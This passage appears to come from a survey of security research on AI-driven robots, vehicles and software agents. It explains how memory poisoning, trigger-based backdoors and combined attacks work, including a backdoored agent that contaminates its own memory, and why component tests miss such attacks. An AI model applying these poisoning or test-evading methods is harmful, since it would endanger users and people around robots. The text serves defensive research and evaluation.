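Shayegani and colleagues tested harmful requests from users, so their model might still obey a sign with a harmless-looking command. Their result still helps explain why fine-tuning sometimes makes attacks through untrusted text easier and sometimes makes them harder. The direction seems to depend on the response that the fine-tuning examples pair with such text, in the kind of output that the robot will act on. Extraction became easier after training on the poisoned medical examples, which showed retrieved text being copied, while attacks became harder after training on the Gemini examples, which showed the model continuing the user's original task despite planted commands. Ordinary medical answers demonstrated neither response, and their effect varied with the wording of the attack.

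This explanation combines experiments on different models and tasks, and nobody has yet varied this one property in a robot. A builder could do so by fine-tuning two copies of a driving model on the same recordings. One copy's training data would also include scenes with misleading signs, each paired with the manoeuvre of a driver who rightly ignored the sign. Both copies would need many examples of genuine signs. The locations-only model in the table, which was trained without harmless text requests to balance its refusals, refused 55% of the harmless requests. A car with the equivalent fault would ignore genuine stop signs as well as misleading signs.

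## Memory that carries an attack into later tasks

A misleading sign can affect a robot that has no memory only while the robot's camera can see the sign. If the robot has a memory, it may record what the sign said, and that record can influence it long after somebody has taken the sign away.

Suppose a delivery robot reads a false notice that a footpath is closed, and drives through a car park instead. After the delivery, it stores a record that the footpath was closed and the car park route worked. A week later the notice has gone, and the robot has a parcel for another house in the same street. Its description of the street resembles the stored record, so it retrieves the record and drives through the car park again. It then stores a second record like the first, even though nobody has interfered with the robot since the first day.

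The loop from the first section needs one more symbol to describe this. Let $M_t$ be everything in the memory at time $t$. The retrieved context $m_t$ is a small part of it, and each task ends with a write:

$$m_t = R(M_t, o_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, o_t, a_t, r_{t+1})$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval rule and $U$ is the writing rule. The observation $o_t$ appears in both because it supplies the content of new records and the search query for finding old ones. In BALD's knowledge attack, by contrast, a contributor wrote the database entry and the agent never added to the database.

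Saving information to memory can also change it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent sometimes recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it. A robot that was unsure whether it had read the notice correctly might likewise store the closure as a fact.

Most measurements in this section come from software agents that read documents, send emails or operate a screen. The exceptions are a driving agent in *AgentPoison* and the robots and vehicles in a study of contextual backdoors.

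### Written, retrieved and used

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines three stages that an attack through memory must complete. First, the agent must write the attacker's information to memory with its meaning intact. Second, it must retrieve the resulting record in a later task. Third, the record must change what the agent does, since agents sometimes retrieve a record and ignore it.

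The invented figures below follow 1,000 robots that each read a false notice.

| Stage | Robots | Share of the previous stage (%) | Share of all robots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notice | 1,000 | – | 100 |
| Wrote it to memory | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Retrieved it in a later task | 300 | 50 | 30 |
| Acted on it | 240 | 80 | 24 |

The notice changed the later behaviour of only 24% of the robots ($0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8$). A researcher could correctly report 60%, 50% or 80% as a success rate, but each figure covers only one stage of the attack.

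*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known figure on memory poisoning. It introduces MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks on two software agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. The attacker can't access the memory directly and can only place text where the agent will read it, such as a web page or an email. The average "attack success rate", meaning the share of attacks in which the malicious instruction reached the memory, was 50.46%. Of those stored instructions, 41.05% affected the agent's behaviour in a later session.

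Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack, and then averaging, gives an estimate of the end-to-end rate.

| Agent | Written (%) | Affected a later session, if written (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25 | 17.40 | about 5 |
| Hermes | 66.67 | 64.70 | about 43 |

The average for the two agents is about 24%, less than half the headline figure, and it doesn't represent either agent well. Ranking attacks by write rate can also be misleading. On OpenClaw, an instruction that took effect when the user gave an ordinary "yes" reached memory in 68% of cases, while a plain command to remember something did so in 18%. But the plain command was much more likely to affect behaviour once stored, so the two attacks succeeded end to end at similar rates, about 9% and 8%.

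Dash and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the agents to their design. Hermes stores information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. A robot builder who wants experience to improve later performance has good reasons to choose a design closer to Hermes. The benchmark used only one language model and gave the agent some of the malicious text directly instead of making the agent fetch it, so the rates could be quite different in other settings.

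The stages also interfere with one another. Zang and colleagues examined four earlier attacks on four memory systems. When they reworded the malicious text to make it easier to retrieve, the rate at which agents preserved its meaning in memory fell from 59.4% to 47.3%. Summarising and rewriting by the memory system then made retrieval harder, reducing the retrieval rate from 93.1% for original text placed directly in memory to 77.9% for processed text. An attacker who improves one stage may therefore gain nothing overall. Retrieval also does not guarantee use. With MINJA, another earlier attack, the agents retrieved a poisoned record in 87.6% of cases but pursued the attacker's goal in 48.2%.

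In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single poisoned observation through long sequences of tasks with five memory systems. In four of the systems, at least part of the malicious text reached memory in about 98% or more of runs. Agents using those four systems pursued the attacker's goal in only 8% to 21% of later tasks.

Yang and colleagues also distinguished persistence, where the agent keeps retrieving the original poisoned record, from propagation, where it writes the malicious content into new records during later tasks, as the delivery robot did with its second trip through the car park. With the memory system A-MEM, 32% of the tasks in which the agent retrieved poisoned content involved both the original record and newer copies. That share rose to 50% when the researchers tuned the malicious text to the memory system.

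The attack was weaker when the memory already held many records, because the poisoned record had to compete with them. Agents that started with about 50 earlier conversations in memory pursued the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, but with the worst-affected system they still did so at least once in 45% of runs. For a robot that works all day, a small chance per task can add up to a large chance of pursuing the attacker's goal at least once.

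### Poisoned memories and clean weights

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) presented an early attack that changes an agent's memory but not its weights. The attacker adds a few false past cases to the memory and later puts a trigger phrase into the agent's query. The researchers tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. For the driving agent, the attacker's target action could be a sudden stop.

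The trigger mainly controls retrieval. Chen and colleagues searched for a phrase that moves the vector of any query containing it into a small region far from ordinary queries. The false cases contain the same phrase, so they lie in that region too. Queries with the phrase therefore retrieve them, while ordinary queries are too far away to do so. As with BadChain's poisoned examples, the model then imitates the action that the false cases recommend. The attack needs both the altered memory and the altered query to succeed.

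The study's abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80%. Its introduction gives success rates of 82% for retrieval and 63% end to end, so the abstract's figure appears to refer to retrieval alone. If every successful attack went through retrieval, the agents carried out the attacker's action about 77% of the time when they retrieved a false record. The attack altered less than 0.1% of the memory and reduced normal performance by less than one percentage point.

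In a car, the attacker again has difficulty getting the phrase into a query, because the agent writes its own queries. Unless they break into the running system, they would have to find a physical scene that makes the perception program produce the phrase.

*MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker places a false account of a successful past task in material that a software agent reads during normal work. The agent stores the account as experience and follows it when a similar task comes up. The delivery robot's problem is similar, but the robot really did drive through the car park, so checking that the recorded trip took place would not reveal anything wrong.

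*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack with a different kind of delay. (This is the attack through poisoned examples that the survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues summarises.) The target is a language model that writes short programs for a robot, guided by examples of instructions and matching programs. The attacker poisons some of these examples so that the model writes a program with a hidden defect when a user's request contains a certain word. The robot runs the program normally until its camera detects a certain object, which activates the defect.

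The harmful behaviour requires the poisoned examples, the word and the object, but no change to the weights. The program serves as the memory because it carries the attacker's influence from the time it is written until the object appears. An engineer who tests the program in a room without the object will see it work normally.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on systems for household planning and robot manipulation, and report that it also succeeded against real autonomous vehicles. Their study provides the most physical evidence in this section. The attacker has to control the examples, for instance by running the model as an online service with the examples already in place. A builder who wrote the examples in-house would avoid the attack, but one who copied them from a public source might not. The agent never writes to the poisoned examples, so the attack doesn't grow stronger with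 use.

### A backdoor that waits for memory

*EvolvAttack* combines altered weights, a visual trigger and a memory that the agent fills by itself. Zou, Xiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *PoisonedRAG*, fine-tuned small vision-language models to operate phones, computers and websites from screenshots. The trigger is a small coloured patch on the screen. The attack adds a command that requests the user's information. The researchers logged this command but never carried it out.

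The attacker supplies the fine-tuned model and afterwards has no access to its weights or to the agent's memory. The model learns its behaviour from four combinations of trigger and memory.

| | Memory empty or clean | Memory contains the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|
| **No trigger on the screen** | Normal action | Normal action |
| **Trigger on the screen** | Normal action, with rare exceptions | Attacker's action |

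The model learns to attack only from training examples that combine the trigger with a contaminated memory. Examples with neither preserve ordinary performance. Examples with the trigger but no contaminated memory keep the backdoor inactive if somebody tests the model with the correct trigger before any memory has accumulated. Examples with a contaminated memory but no trigger prevent that memory from causing the attacker's action by itself.

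The results closely match this design. With the trigger and no memory, attack success was 0.5% according to the study's abstract and 0.00 in its tables. With a contaminated memory and no trigger, the false alarm rate was also 0.00. When both were present, the attack succeeded in over 95% of cases within 100 interactions, according to the abstract. In the detailed results, success in a simplified memory simulation was 100% with the largest of the three models and between 84% and 100% with the smallest.

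Zou and colleagues also removed parts of the training to test whether all of them were necessary. Without the lower-left combination, the model attacked in 93% of triggered cases even with an empty memory, like an ordinary backdoor. Without the upper-right one, it produced false alarms on 97% of ordinary screens. This second result also confirms that the memory in this test contained the attacker's action, so a clean memory doesn't explain the 0.00 for memory alone.

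For the altered weights, then, the interaction term between trigger and memory is between 0.95 and 1. The evidence for the third component, the weights, is less complete. A model with benign fine-tuning never produced the attacker's action, but the published result omits the contents of its memory. A stricter test would give that model the trigger and a memory full of the attacker's action, because a clean model might copy what it retrieved. The closest comparison is a separate attack that planted malicious records for an unaltered model and succeeded 10% of the time.

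The backdoored model's normal performance is also hard to interpret. It chose the correct action in the correct place on about 50% of screens, compared with 31% for the model with benign fine-tuning. A backdoor shouldn't improve normal performance, so the two models probably differed in other ways too.

### How the agent fills its own memory

If the attack needs a contaminated memory and the attacker can't access the memory, the agent has to contaminate it. The "rare exceptions" in the table are there for this purpose. In training, a small share of the examples with a trigger and a clean memory had the attacker's action as their answer, so after release the agent occasionally produces that action when it sees the trigger.

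The feedback then takes four steps.

1. The agent sees the trigger, and by chance its output includes the attacker's action.
2. The ordinary writing rule stores this output as past experience.
3. In a later task the agent retrieves the record. If the trigger is on the screen again, the attacker's action is now more likely.
4. The agent stores the new output too, so a larger share of its memory contains the attacker's action.

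If $c_t$ is the share of retrieved records that contain the attacker's action, the chance of an attack on a triggered screen is an increasing function $g(c_t)$ that starts near zero and approaches 1. Each attack tends to raise $c_t$, which makes the next attack more likely even though the weights don't change.

Zou and colleagues ran the model in four published screen-operating agents with different kinds of memory. The agents first attacked in the 20th, 21st, 3rd and 20th interactions. The attack rate then rose immediately in two agents and stayed low for several dozen interactions in the other two. Eventually, all four attacked on every triggered screen.

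Those first attacks came sooner than a rate of 0.5% would suggest. If each triggered screen carried a 0.5% chance, an agent would have only a 10% chance of attacking within 21 interactions:

$$1 - 0.995^{21} \approx 0.10$$

All four agents did so. The likely explanation is that the 0.5% applies to an agent with no memory, while the main version of the training placed the rare exceptions in cases with a few harmless records. An agent may therefore become more dangerous after some ordinary use, before its memory contains anything malicious.

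The feedback also complicates the definition of a joint vulnerability. At any one moment, the attack needs altered weights, a trigger and contaminated memory, so a clean memory prevents it. But when the researchers deleted every contaminated record after 13 interactions, the agent contaminated its memory again and the attack's success rate returned to 100%. Over a long enough run, the altered weights and a recurring trigger are enough, because together they contaminate the memory.

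The test conditions helped the attack in two ways. First, the researchers showed the same 100 screenshots twice to make 200 interactions, so in the second half an agent could find a record of the exact screen in front of it. Second, every screen contained the trigger. In a separate test where only 10% of the screens had it at first and the share then rose in steps, attack success climbed more gradually.

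### From a screen to a robot

Zou and colleagues mention a household assistant as a possible target, but they didn't test a robot or a simulated body. They replayed recorded screenshots, so the agent's actions never changed what it saw next. Extending their result to embodied systems is therefore an inference, and several physical differences affect whether it holds.

On the screen, the agent clicked the correct button and also issued the attacker's extra command, so the attack could succeed without spoiling the user's task. A car can't brake and accelerate at the same time. If the harmful action replaces the correct one, the passengers will probably notice the first time it happens, but the feedback depends on many occurrences.

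The robot would also save the outcome of the action to its memory. A memory like DiLu's, which held corrected versions of decisions that had led to a collision, might break the feedback loop by replacing the attacker's action with a better one. It would protect less against harm that the robot doesn't recognise, such as carrying a parcel to the wrong address. The robot would record that delivery as a success, and a system that favours successful experience would then retrieve it more often.

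A physical trigger has to recur as well. In one of the *EvolvAttack* tests, the memory held 40 records. If a robot with a similar memory saw the trigger once every 100 tasks and discarded its oldest records first, it would delete each contaminated record before the trigger came back. An object beside a delivery robot's daily route, or in the home where a household robot works, would recur often enough. A rare trigger would be more useful if the memory kept records indefinitely, provided the agent could still find the right record among thousands.

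The object must then be recognisable each time. The patch on the screen had a constant size and colour, while a real object looks different as the robot moves, which may be one reason visible triggers worked less well on Guo and colleagues' real arm. This variation could interfere with the backdoor by preventing the model from recognising the object or the retriever from matching the new scene to the old record.

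Finally, the screen agents stored text and added it to the next input in the form the model had seen during training. A language planner with a memory of past cases works similarly. Many VLAs have no such memory. Some retrieve recorded movements, but nobody has shown that a contaminated movement would feed back in the same way. In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues classify robots that combine memory with software tools as future systems.

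### Retraining on the agent's own records

The feedback in *EvolvAttack* runs only through memory, because the weights stay fixed after release. But robot builders often want to fine-tune the next version on recordings from deployed machines. An attack could then pass from the weights into the memory, then into the recordings, and then into the next version's weights.

No experiment described here tests that whole loop. The nearest evidence concerns agents that turn past tasks into reusable written procedures, or skills, and then derive new skills from the old ones. Lin and colleagues report that removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it. When an agent learns from its own output, the effects of harmful experience can apparently persist after its source is removed. But the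 skills in that study were stored separately from the model, so the result doesn't establish that the same would happen with weights.

Dash and colleagues describe a related weakness in Hermes, which revises its skills after using them. They argue from the agent's design that if a poisoned step causes no error, Hermes treats it as confirmed and builds later revisions around it. They measured the writing of a poisoned skill and its effect in a later session, but did not follow the skill through repeated revisions.

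The rest is conjecture, though some of it follows fairly directly from results already described. A few contaminated recordings might be enough even in a very large collection of logs, if the finding by Souly and colleagues carries over to robots. Builders would probably first filter the logs to keep only successful tasks. That would remove many recordings in which a harmful action had spoiled the task, but not those with an extra action like the one in *EvolvAttack*, which left the task intact.

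Retraining might also make the backdoor easier to find. If the builder trains on the camera images and the robot's actions but leaves out the records the robot had retrieved, the new examples would connect the trigger directly to the harmful action. The next model might then attack even with an empty memory, as the screen agents did in 93% of cases when their training lacked the lower-left combination. A tester who knew the trigger could therefore expose the backdoor before release.

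To test this, a researcher could take a clean model and fine-tune one copy on logs from an attacked robot and another on the same logs without the contaminated recordings. The researcher would then empty both copies' memory and show them the trigger. If only the first copy carried out the attack, the backdoor would have reached a new model through its training logs, even though the attacker never had access to that model.

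## Why tests of single components miss joint vulnerabilities

A builder who downloads a model from one supplier and buys a database from another will probably test both before installing them in a car. The argument that such tests can't establish the car's safety has three premises:

1. A test of one component holds the others in a clean reference state.
2. Harm may occur only when two or more components are outside that state.
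3. An attacker with access to part of the system can bring about such a combination.

If all three are true, a system can pass every component test and still be dangerous. Separate tests of the weights, the database and the scene measure $Y_{100}$, $Y_{010}$ and $Y_{001}$ in the notation for the eight combinations of clean and altered parts. These can all be 0 when $Y_{111}$ is 1.

Component tests can still uncover failures that need only one altered component, but nobody knows what share of real failures those are.

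### What a component test holds fixed

Engineers have a good reason to change one thing at a time. If they replace the model, the database and the test route together and the car crashes, they don't know which change to undo.

Somebody testing the model alone can still feed it odd scene descriptions and false past cases. If the model drove safely on every input that the rest of the car could send it, testing the model would be enough, whatever the condition of the database and the scene. An engineer can test every input to a simple controller that accepts a whole number from 0 to 100, because there are only 101 of them, but a language model accepts pages of text, which allows far too many inputs to test. Even if the tester knew that the trigger was a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be a trillion phrases to try.

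Another exception is proof that a component is clean, as opposed to a test of how it behaves. A joint vulnerability causes no harm when any one of the necessary components is clean, so an inspector who could prove that the database was clean would rule out every joint attack that depends on altering it, without running the car. Such proof is hard to obtain. The planted case in BALD's knowledge attack gave correct advice, and even honest fine-tuning can leave a model in a state that makes an attack possible.

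### Three studies that came before BALD

Researchers also hold most of a system fixed. Jiao and colleagues argued that earlier work had not dealt with the combination of fine-tuning, retrieval and grounding, and they cited three studies.

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can change the prompt but not the training data or the weights. It focuses on commercial models, which customers can query but whose internals they can't access. The attacker might run a prompt-writing service or intercept a user's messages. The attack needs both poisoned worked examples and a trigger in the question, so it already depends on two parts of the prompt together.

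*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does not address the question either. Its attack, AdvICL, alters letters and words in the worked examples until the model misclassifies a text. On the topic-classification dataset DBpedia, the attack made LLaMA-7B fail on 97.7% of the texts it had previously classified correctly when the model received eight examples, and on 59.4% when it received one. A driving agent that retrieves more past cases might likewise be more vulnerable, although AdvICL could alter every example and a database contributor may control only one. Jiao and colleagues group AdvICL with backdoor attacks, but it has no trigger. The altered examples are enough to cause the error, so the weakness lies in one component.

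Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) came closest to BALD in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of software agents that shop online or use tools. In one version, Adidas products in a shop's search results triggered the agent to buy Adidas without considering better alternatives. After fine-tuning on data with 50 poisoned examples, the agent did this in 78% of trials, compared with 9% for a model without them. Like BALD's scene attack, this failure requires both altered weights and a particular observation, in this case a web page rather than a street.

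| Study | What the attacker altered | What stayed fixed | What the experiment could not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain (Xiang and colleagues) | Worked examples and the question | Weights and training data | Whether altered weights would react to harmless-looking examples, whether a retriever would fetch them, and any physical effect |
| AdvICL (Wang and colleagues) | Worked examples | Weights and the question | Any failure that waits for a trigger or for altered weights, and any physical effect |
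| Shopping and tool agents (Yang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning data | The online shop and the tools, with no poisoned database or memory | Whether a stored record could deliver the trigger, and any physical effect |

The complaint by Jiao and colleagues describes these studies accurately, but it is less fair as a criticism because none of the three was meant to study robots. The studies' restrictions also make their results easier to interpret. AdvICL changes only the examples, so the examples must have caused the errors, and BadChain's success is more worrying because its attacker never changes the weights. BALD has similar gaps. Its models read written scenes instead of images, and Jiao and colleagues reported no false alarm rate for the knowledge attack.

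Yang and colleagues also tried to detect the altered weights by looking for anomalies in the model's internal activity. They set their detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean examples. It missed every poisoned example of the search-result attack, even when they specified which step to check.

### Where the harm lies, and who can reach it

The second premise holds if at least one system is harmless after each change alone but harmful after several together. BALD's results show this for the weights and the marker, and *EvolvAttack*'s results show it for the trigger and the memory.

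Most attacks are less well hidden, and ordinary tests would catch some of them. After BALD's scene attack, for instance, GPT-3.5 made errors in 22% of normal motorway decisions. The attack on the shopping agent was harder to detect. On requests unrelated to sneakers, the attacked agent scored 65.1 for how well it served the user, compared with 58.6 for the clean model. When the search results contained the trigger, it scored 40.0, compared with the clean model's 64.5, but it still completed 89% of those requests, slightly more than the clean model's 86%. A tester who counted only completed purchases would probably have missed the attack, even when the trigger was present.

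The third premise can hold even when an attacker has access to only one part of a system, because they sometimes don't need to alter the others. In *EvolvAttack*, the agent contaminated its own memory. Yang and colleagues point out that a trigger can be ordinary, such as a wish to buy sneakers, so users activate the backdoor without knowing it. A car's passengers could do the same by choosing a route past a certain kind of building.

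A common trigger is also easier to find in testing. If it occurs in one scene in 1,000, a random test of 3,000 scenes has a 95% chance of including it. If it occurs in one scene in a million, the chance is only 0.3%. The attacker can still benefit from such a rare trigger because a fleet encounters far more scenes than the test includes. A fleet that handles ten million scenes a day would meet the trigger about ten times daily.

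### How a survey files combined attacks

For their survey, Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on embodied agents and 61 of defences, up to 15 August 2026. They labelled each record with one or more of twelve attack surfaces. The table shows eight of these surfaces.

| Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action, code and tool interfaces | 29 | 46 |
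| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| Signs and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |
| World state, including the robot's own position | 4 | 8 |
| Context, memory and retrieval | 2 | 2 |

Defences tend to focus on actions because researchers who can't trust the model add a final safeguard between it and the motors. Liu and colleagues warn that a monitor placed there may detect a dangerous movement but miss a poisoned memory.

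In the coding table behind these counts, eight attack records carry the supply-chain label together with a label for the scene, the sensors or the world state. One record combines supply chain with retrieval, and another combines retrieval with the scene and sensors. No record has all three kinds of label. These numbers probably overstate the number of joint attacks in the survey, because a second label may mark a component that only passed on the effect of an attack on another.

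BALD's knowledge attack could have been the first record with all three attack surfaces, but Liu and colleagues' survey gave BALD a world-state label and no retrieval label. This seems to be because the survey treats BALD's scene and knowledge triggers together, as cases where the state of the environment activates a backdoor. That is reasonable, since the scene determines when the planted text reaches the model, but the resulting record doesn't show that someone altered the database.

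Their rule bases an attack's primary label on the first boundary that the adversary compromises, which shows a builder where the attacker gets in. It keeps a backdoor with a visual trigger from counting primarily as a camera attack, and it stops every attack that ends in a wrong movement from counting as an attack on the motors. But any attack that involves tampered weights gets the primary label "supply chain", regardless of what else it needs. A builder who looked up BALD under that label would rightly learn to check where the model came from, but would not learn that a clean database would also have stopped the knowledge attack.

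Li and colleagues, whose survey of embodied AI draws on more than 500 papers, sort threats by layers of capability, from perception to agents with memory and tools. They also describe how a breach of an inner layer can cascade outward, but such a cascade can begin with a single altered part.

Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers on an attack surface doesn't measure its danger. They attribute the many studies of perception and action partly to the popularity of vision-language-action models (VLAs) and to the ease of building numerical tests for images and movements. Only two attack records concern memory and retrieval. Researchers may have neglected a serious problem, or few robots may yet have a memory worth attacking. The counts may also change quickly, since 30 of the 58 attack records date from the first seven and a half months of 2026.

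### Testing the whole system

If component tests aren't enough, the builder could test the assembled car, which removes much of the difficulty. The tester only has to vary the scene, and doesn't need to know whether somebody has altered the weights or the database, because the test uses the installed versions of both.

It still has to vary in the right way, and the database and model may change after the test. To cover attacks that haven't happened yet, a tester would have to introduce alterations deliberately. Liu and colleagues propose a shared benchmark in which researchers would run the same tasks normally and under seven families of attack, such as sensor interference and poisoned memory. They don't ask researchers to combine the families. With $n$ families and $k$ variants of each, the number of conditions with at most $m$ families active at once is

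$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{n}{j} k^j$$

and the number of all possible combinations is $(1+k)^n$. For seven families this gives the following.

| Variants per family | None or one family | Up to three families | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 128 |
| 10 | 71 | 37,171 | about 19.5 million |
| 100 | 701 | about 35 million | about 107 trillion |

The tests in the first row are feasible. With 100 trials per condition and five minutes per trial, one real robot would need about 67 hours for the eight conditions and 44 days for all 128. Testers can also reduce the number of runs by activating several families at once, because a run with all seven active includes 35 different groups of three. In principle, this could reduce the 37,171 conditions in the second row to as few as 1,331 runs.

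These savings help only if the attacker's choice is on the tester's list. BALD's marker was an unusual phrase, and Huang and colleagues computed a surface pattern for their trigger object. A tester who listed 100 phrases and 100 objects could test every combination and still miss the attacker's pair.

Failures that depend on history are even harder to find. The backdoored agents in *EvolvAttack* behaved normally with an empty memory and began to attack after as many as 21 interactions. Ten thousand tests that each started with an empty memory and lasted ten tasks would have missed the agents that took 20 or more interactions. The same 100,000 tasks could be split into 200 runs of 500 tasks, but each run would test only one history. If one history in ten led to the failure, a tester would need 29 long runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and extra hardware would not shorten a single run on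 a physical robot.

*BackdoorAgent* (2026) is a framework for planting a trigger in one part of a software agent and following it through later steps. With a GPT model, the trigger persisted in 43.6% of attacks on planning, 60.3% of attacks on tools and 78.0% of attacks on memory. These differences are some evidence about which parts most need long tests. But each attack entered through one component, so the rates don't show what happens when an attacker alters two.

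Even a robot without a memory is affected by its earlier actions, because each one changes what its camera captures next. A tester who replays recorded images will miss failures that build up in this way.

### From harmful text to physical harm

A tester also has to decide what counts as harm. Chatbot researchers often count an attack as successful if the model writes something it should have refused. For a robot, Liu and colleagues require that the model accept the malicious goal, make a plan that serves it and produce commands the robot can execute, and that those commands have the intended effect.

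They recommend reporting success separately for plans and for physical results. If the plan serves the attacker's goal in $n_{\text{plan}}$ of $N$ trials, and the final physical state fulfils that goal in $n_{\text{final}}$ of them, then

$$\text{planning rate} = \frac{n_{\text{plan}}}{N}, \qquad \text{physical rate} = \frac{n_{\text{final}}}{N}.$$

Suppose an attack gets a household robot to agree to throw a knife in 90 of 100 trials. In 60 of those 90, the robot doesn't throw it because it can't reach the knife, has no throwing skill or stops when its controller predicts a collision. The attack therefore succeeds at the planning stage in 90% of trials but leads to a throw in only 30%. A study that reported only the robot's agreement would make the attack look three times as effective as it was.

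A model's text can also make an attack look less harmful than it is. Liu and colleagues note that a model may give a harmless explanation while the coordinates, speed or grasp target in its command are wrong. If such commands achieved the attacker's goal in 20 of 100 trials, the planning rate could be zero and the physical rate 20%. Shayegani and colleagues observed a related mismatch, described earlier, in a model that mostly reasoned its way to a refusal but still marked the target.

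Checking only the final result can also miss attacks. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to use a particular translation tool for every translation, and the translations were still correct, but whoever ran the tool could have read the user's text. A robot might also knock somebody over on its way to the correct shelf and still end the task in the correct state. This would count toward the physical rate only if the tester had included the collision in the attacker's goal. For attacks on VLAs, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring collisions, broken safety conditions and deviations from the intended path.

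A large interaction term for a joint vulnerability is only as informative as the measure of harm behind it. In BALD's nuScenes tests, the researchers scored a written choice of manoeuvre, so the results are planning rates. Jiao and colleagues also ran some attacks end to end in simulators, but those runs don't measure how often a real car would have hit the bin.

### The sceptical case

The argument from the three premises shows that a system can fail in this way, and a single working example is enough to prove that. A sceptic could accept the argument and still doubt that it matters much, because it doesn't show that robots are likely to fail this way.

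There is little experimental evidence for failures that require three conditions. Of the attacks described here, only BALD's knowledge attack requires altered weights, an altered database and a particular physical scene. *EvolvAttack* also needs three conditions, but it ran on recorded screenshots. Neither study reports rates for all eight combinations of its conditions being present or absent. The evidence is stronger for pairs, mainly weights with a scene or weights with a piece of text, and pairs take far less testing to cover.

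The evidence is also somewhat circular, because Jiao and colleagues trained their model to misbehave only under a certain condition and then found that it did. The result shows that an attacker can build such a model, but gives little evidence of how often combinations go wrong by accident. Accidental failures would be more troubling for builders in general because they wouldn't require a capable attacker. To reveal them, researchers would need to show the same signs to a robot's model before and after benign fine-tuning, and that study is missing.

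Most of the models tested are old. Yang and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B, as BALD did, and the oldest model in the AdvICL experiments was GPT2-XL. The misspelled words that worked against GPT2-XL might not affect a current model. But newer models aren't necessarily safer against every such attack. Xiang and colleagues found that BadChain worked best on GPT-4, the most capable of their four models, and they concluded that stronger reasoning made models more susceptible. GPT-4 is now old too, so it's unclear whether the pattern holds for current models.

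The strongest objection to focusing on joint vulnerabilities is that attackers may have little incentive to exploit them, because each extra condition is another that can fail. An attacker with an independent 50% chance of arranging each of three conditions would succeed one time in eight. On nuScenes, BALD's scene attack succeeded in 78% of target scenes with GPT-3.5, and the knowledge attack in 35.5%. A publisher who could already tamper with the weights might well choose the scene attack, without altering the database. Somebody without access to the weights could put up a misleading sign. Half of the attack records that Liu and colleagues collected involve perception, and many of those attacks don't need an altered model.

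A builder with little time should therefore probably test single components first. Those tests take less work and find the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit. Once builders have fixed these simpler problems, joint attacks may become more attractive to attackers because each altered part can pass inspection on its own, but there is little evidence for this prediction yet.

None of the sources described here reports a joint attack on a robot in everyday use. This is only weak support for the sceptic, because an investigator could easily mistake such an attack for a simpler one. Suppose an altered model, a planted database entry and an object by the road together cause a car to crash. The investigator replays the crash with a clean copy of the database, and the car drives normally. The investigator therefore blames the database, replaces it and closes the case, and the car goes back on the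 road with the altered model.

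## Defences against combined attacks

Replacing the planted database allowed the investigator to stop that crash from recurring, because a joint attack fails once any one of the parts it relies on is restored. A builder can try to restore the weights or the database, but has little control over the scene, since anybody can leave an object by a public road.

The restoration also has to be reliable. If a defence restores a necessary part in a share $r$ of attacks, the rate of harm becomes

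$$(1-r)\,Y_{111} + r\,Y_{000}.$$

A filter that catches nine planted entries in ten therefore leaves about a tenth of the harm. It leaves much more if the attacker can test entries against the filter and submit only the kind that passes, in which case $r$ falls towards zero. Most of the rates below come from attacks not adapted to the defence, so they probably overstate how well it works.

Some defences restore nothing and instead block the harmful action at the end.

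### Deleting suspicious words

Jiao and colleagues tested ONION, a filter that scores each word by how out of place it looks and deletes the highest-scoring words. They applied it to GPT-3.5 on nuScenes street scenes, with the following results in percentages.

| Words deleted | Word attack success | Normal accuracy, word backdoor | Scene attack success | Normal accuracy, scene backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
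| 0 | 100 | 74 | 78 | 64 |
| 1 | 100 | 74 | 78 | 64 |
| 5 | 80 | 74 | 80 | 64 |
| 10 | 24 | 64 | 76 | 60 |

Ten deletions removed most of the word attack's effect, because its trigger is an odd phrase. They barely affected the scene attack, in which every word is part of an ordinary description of a street with a bin in it. Both models also drove worse, by five and two scenes in 50 respectively.

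The filter made each decision take about eight times as long. If a planner normally needs half a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 56 metres before the decision arrived, instead of 7.

In BALD's knowledge attack, the odd phrase is in a stored entry. A builder could filter each entry once, when it arrives, so the filter's delay wouldn't matter. Jiao and colleagues didn't test this.

### Restoring the weights

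Publishers can sign a model file so that a builder can detect any later change. Signing doesn't help against the attacker in BALD, a publisher who alters the model before signing it. As Zheng and Yang point out, a signature shows who issued an object, but not whether the issuer had the authority to change it or changed it correctly.

A builder could instead fine-tune a well-known general model in-house. This avoids relying on an unknown publisher, but an unknown contributor could still poison the training data. Three poisoned recordings among 323 were enough to disable Bühler and Schutera's robot arm. A record of who supplied each recording would let the builder discard everything from one contributor and fine-tune again, though it wouldn't prevent the poisoning. None of the studies described here measured how many backdoored models an origin check would stop.

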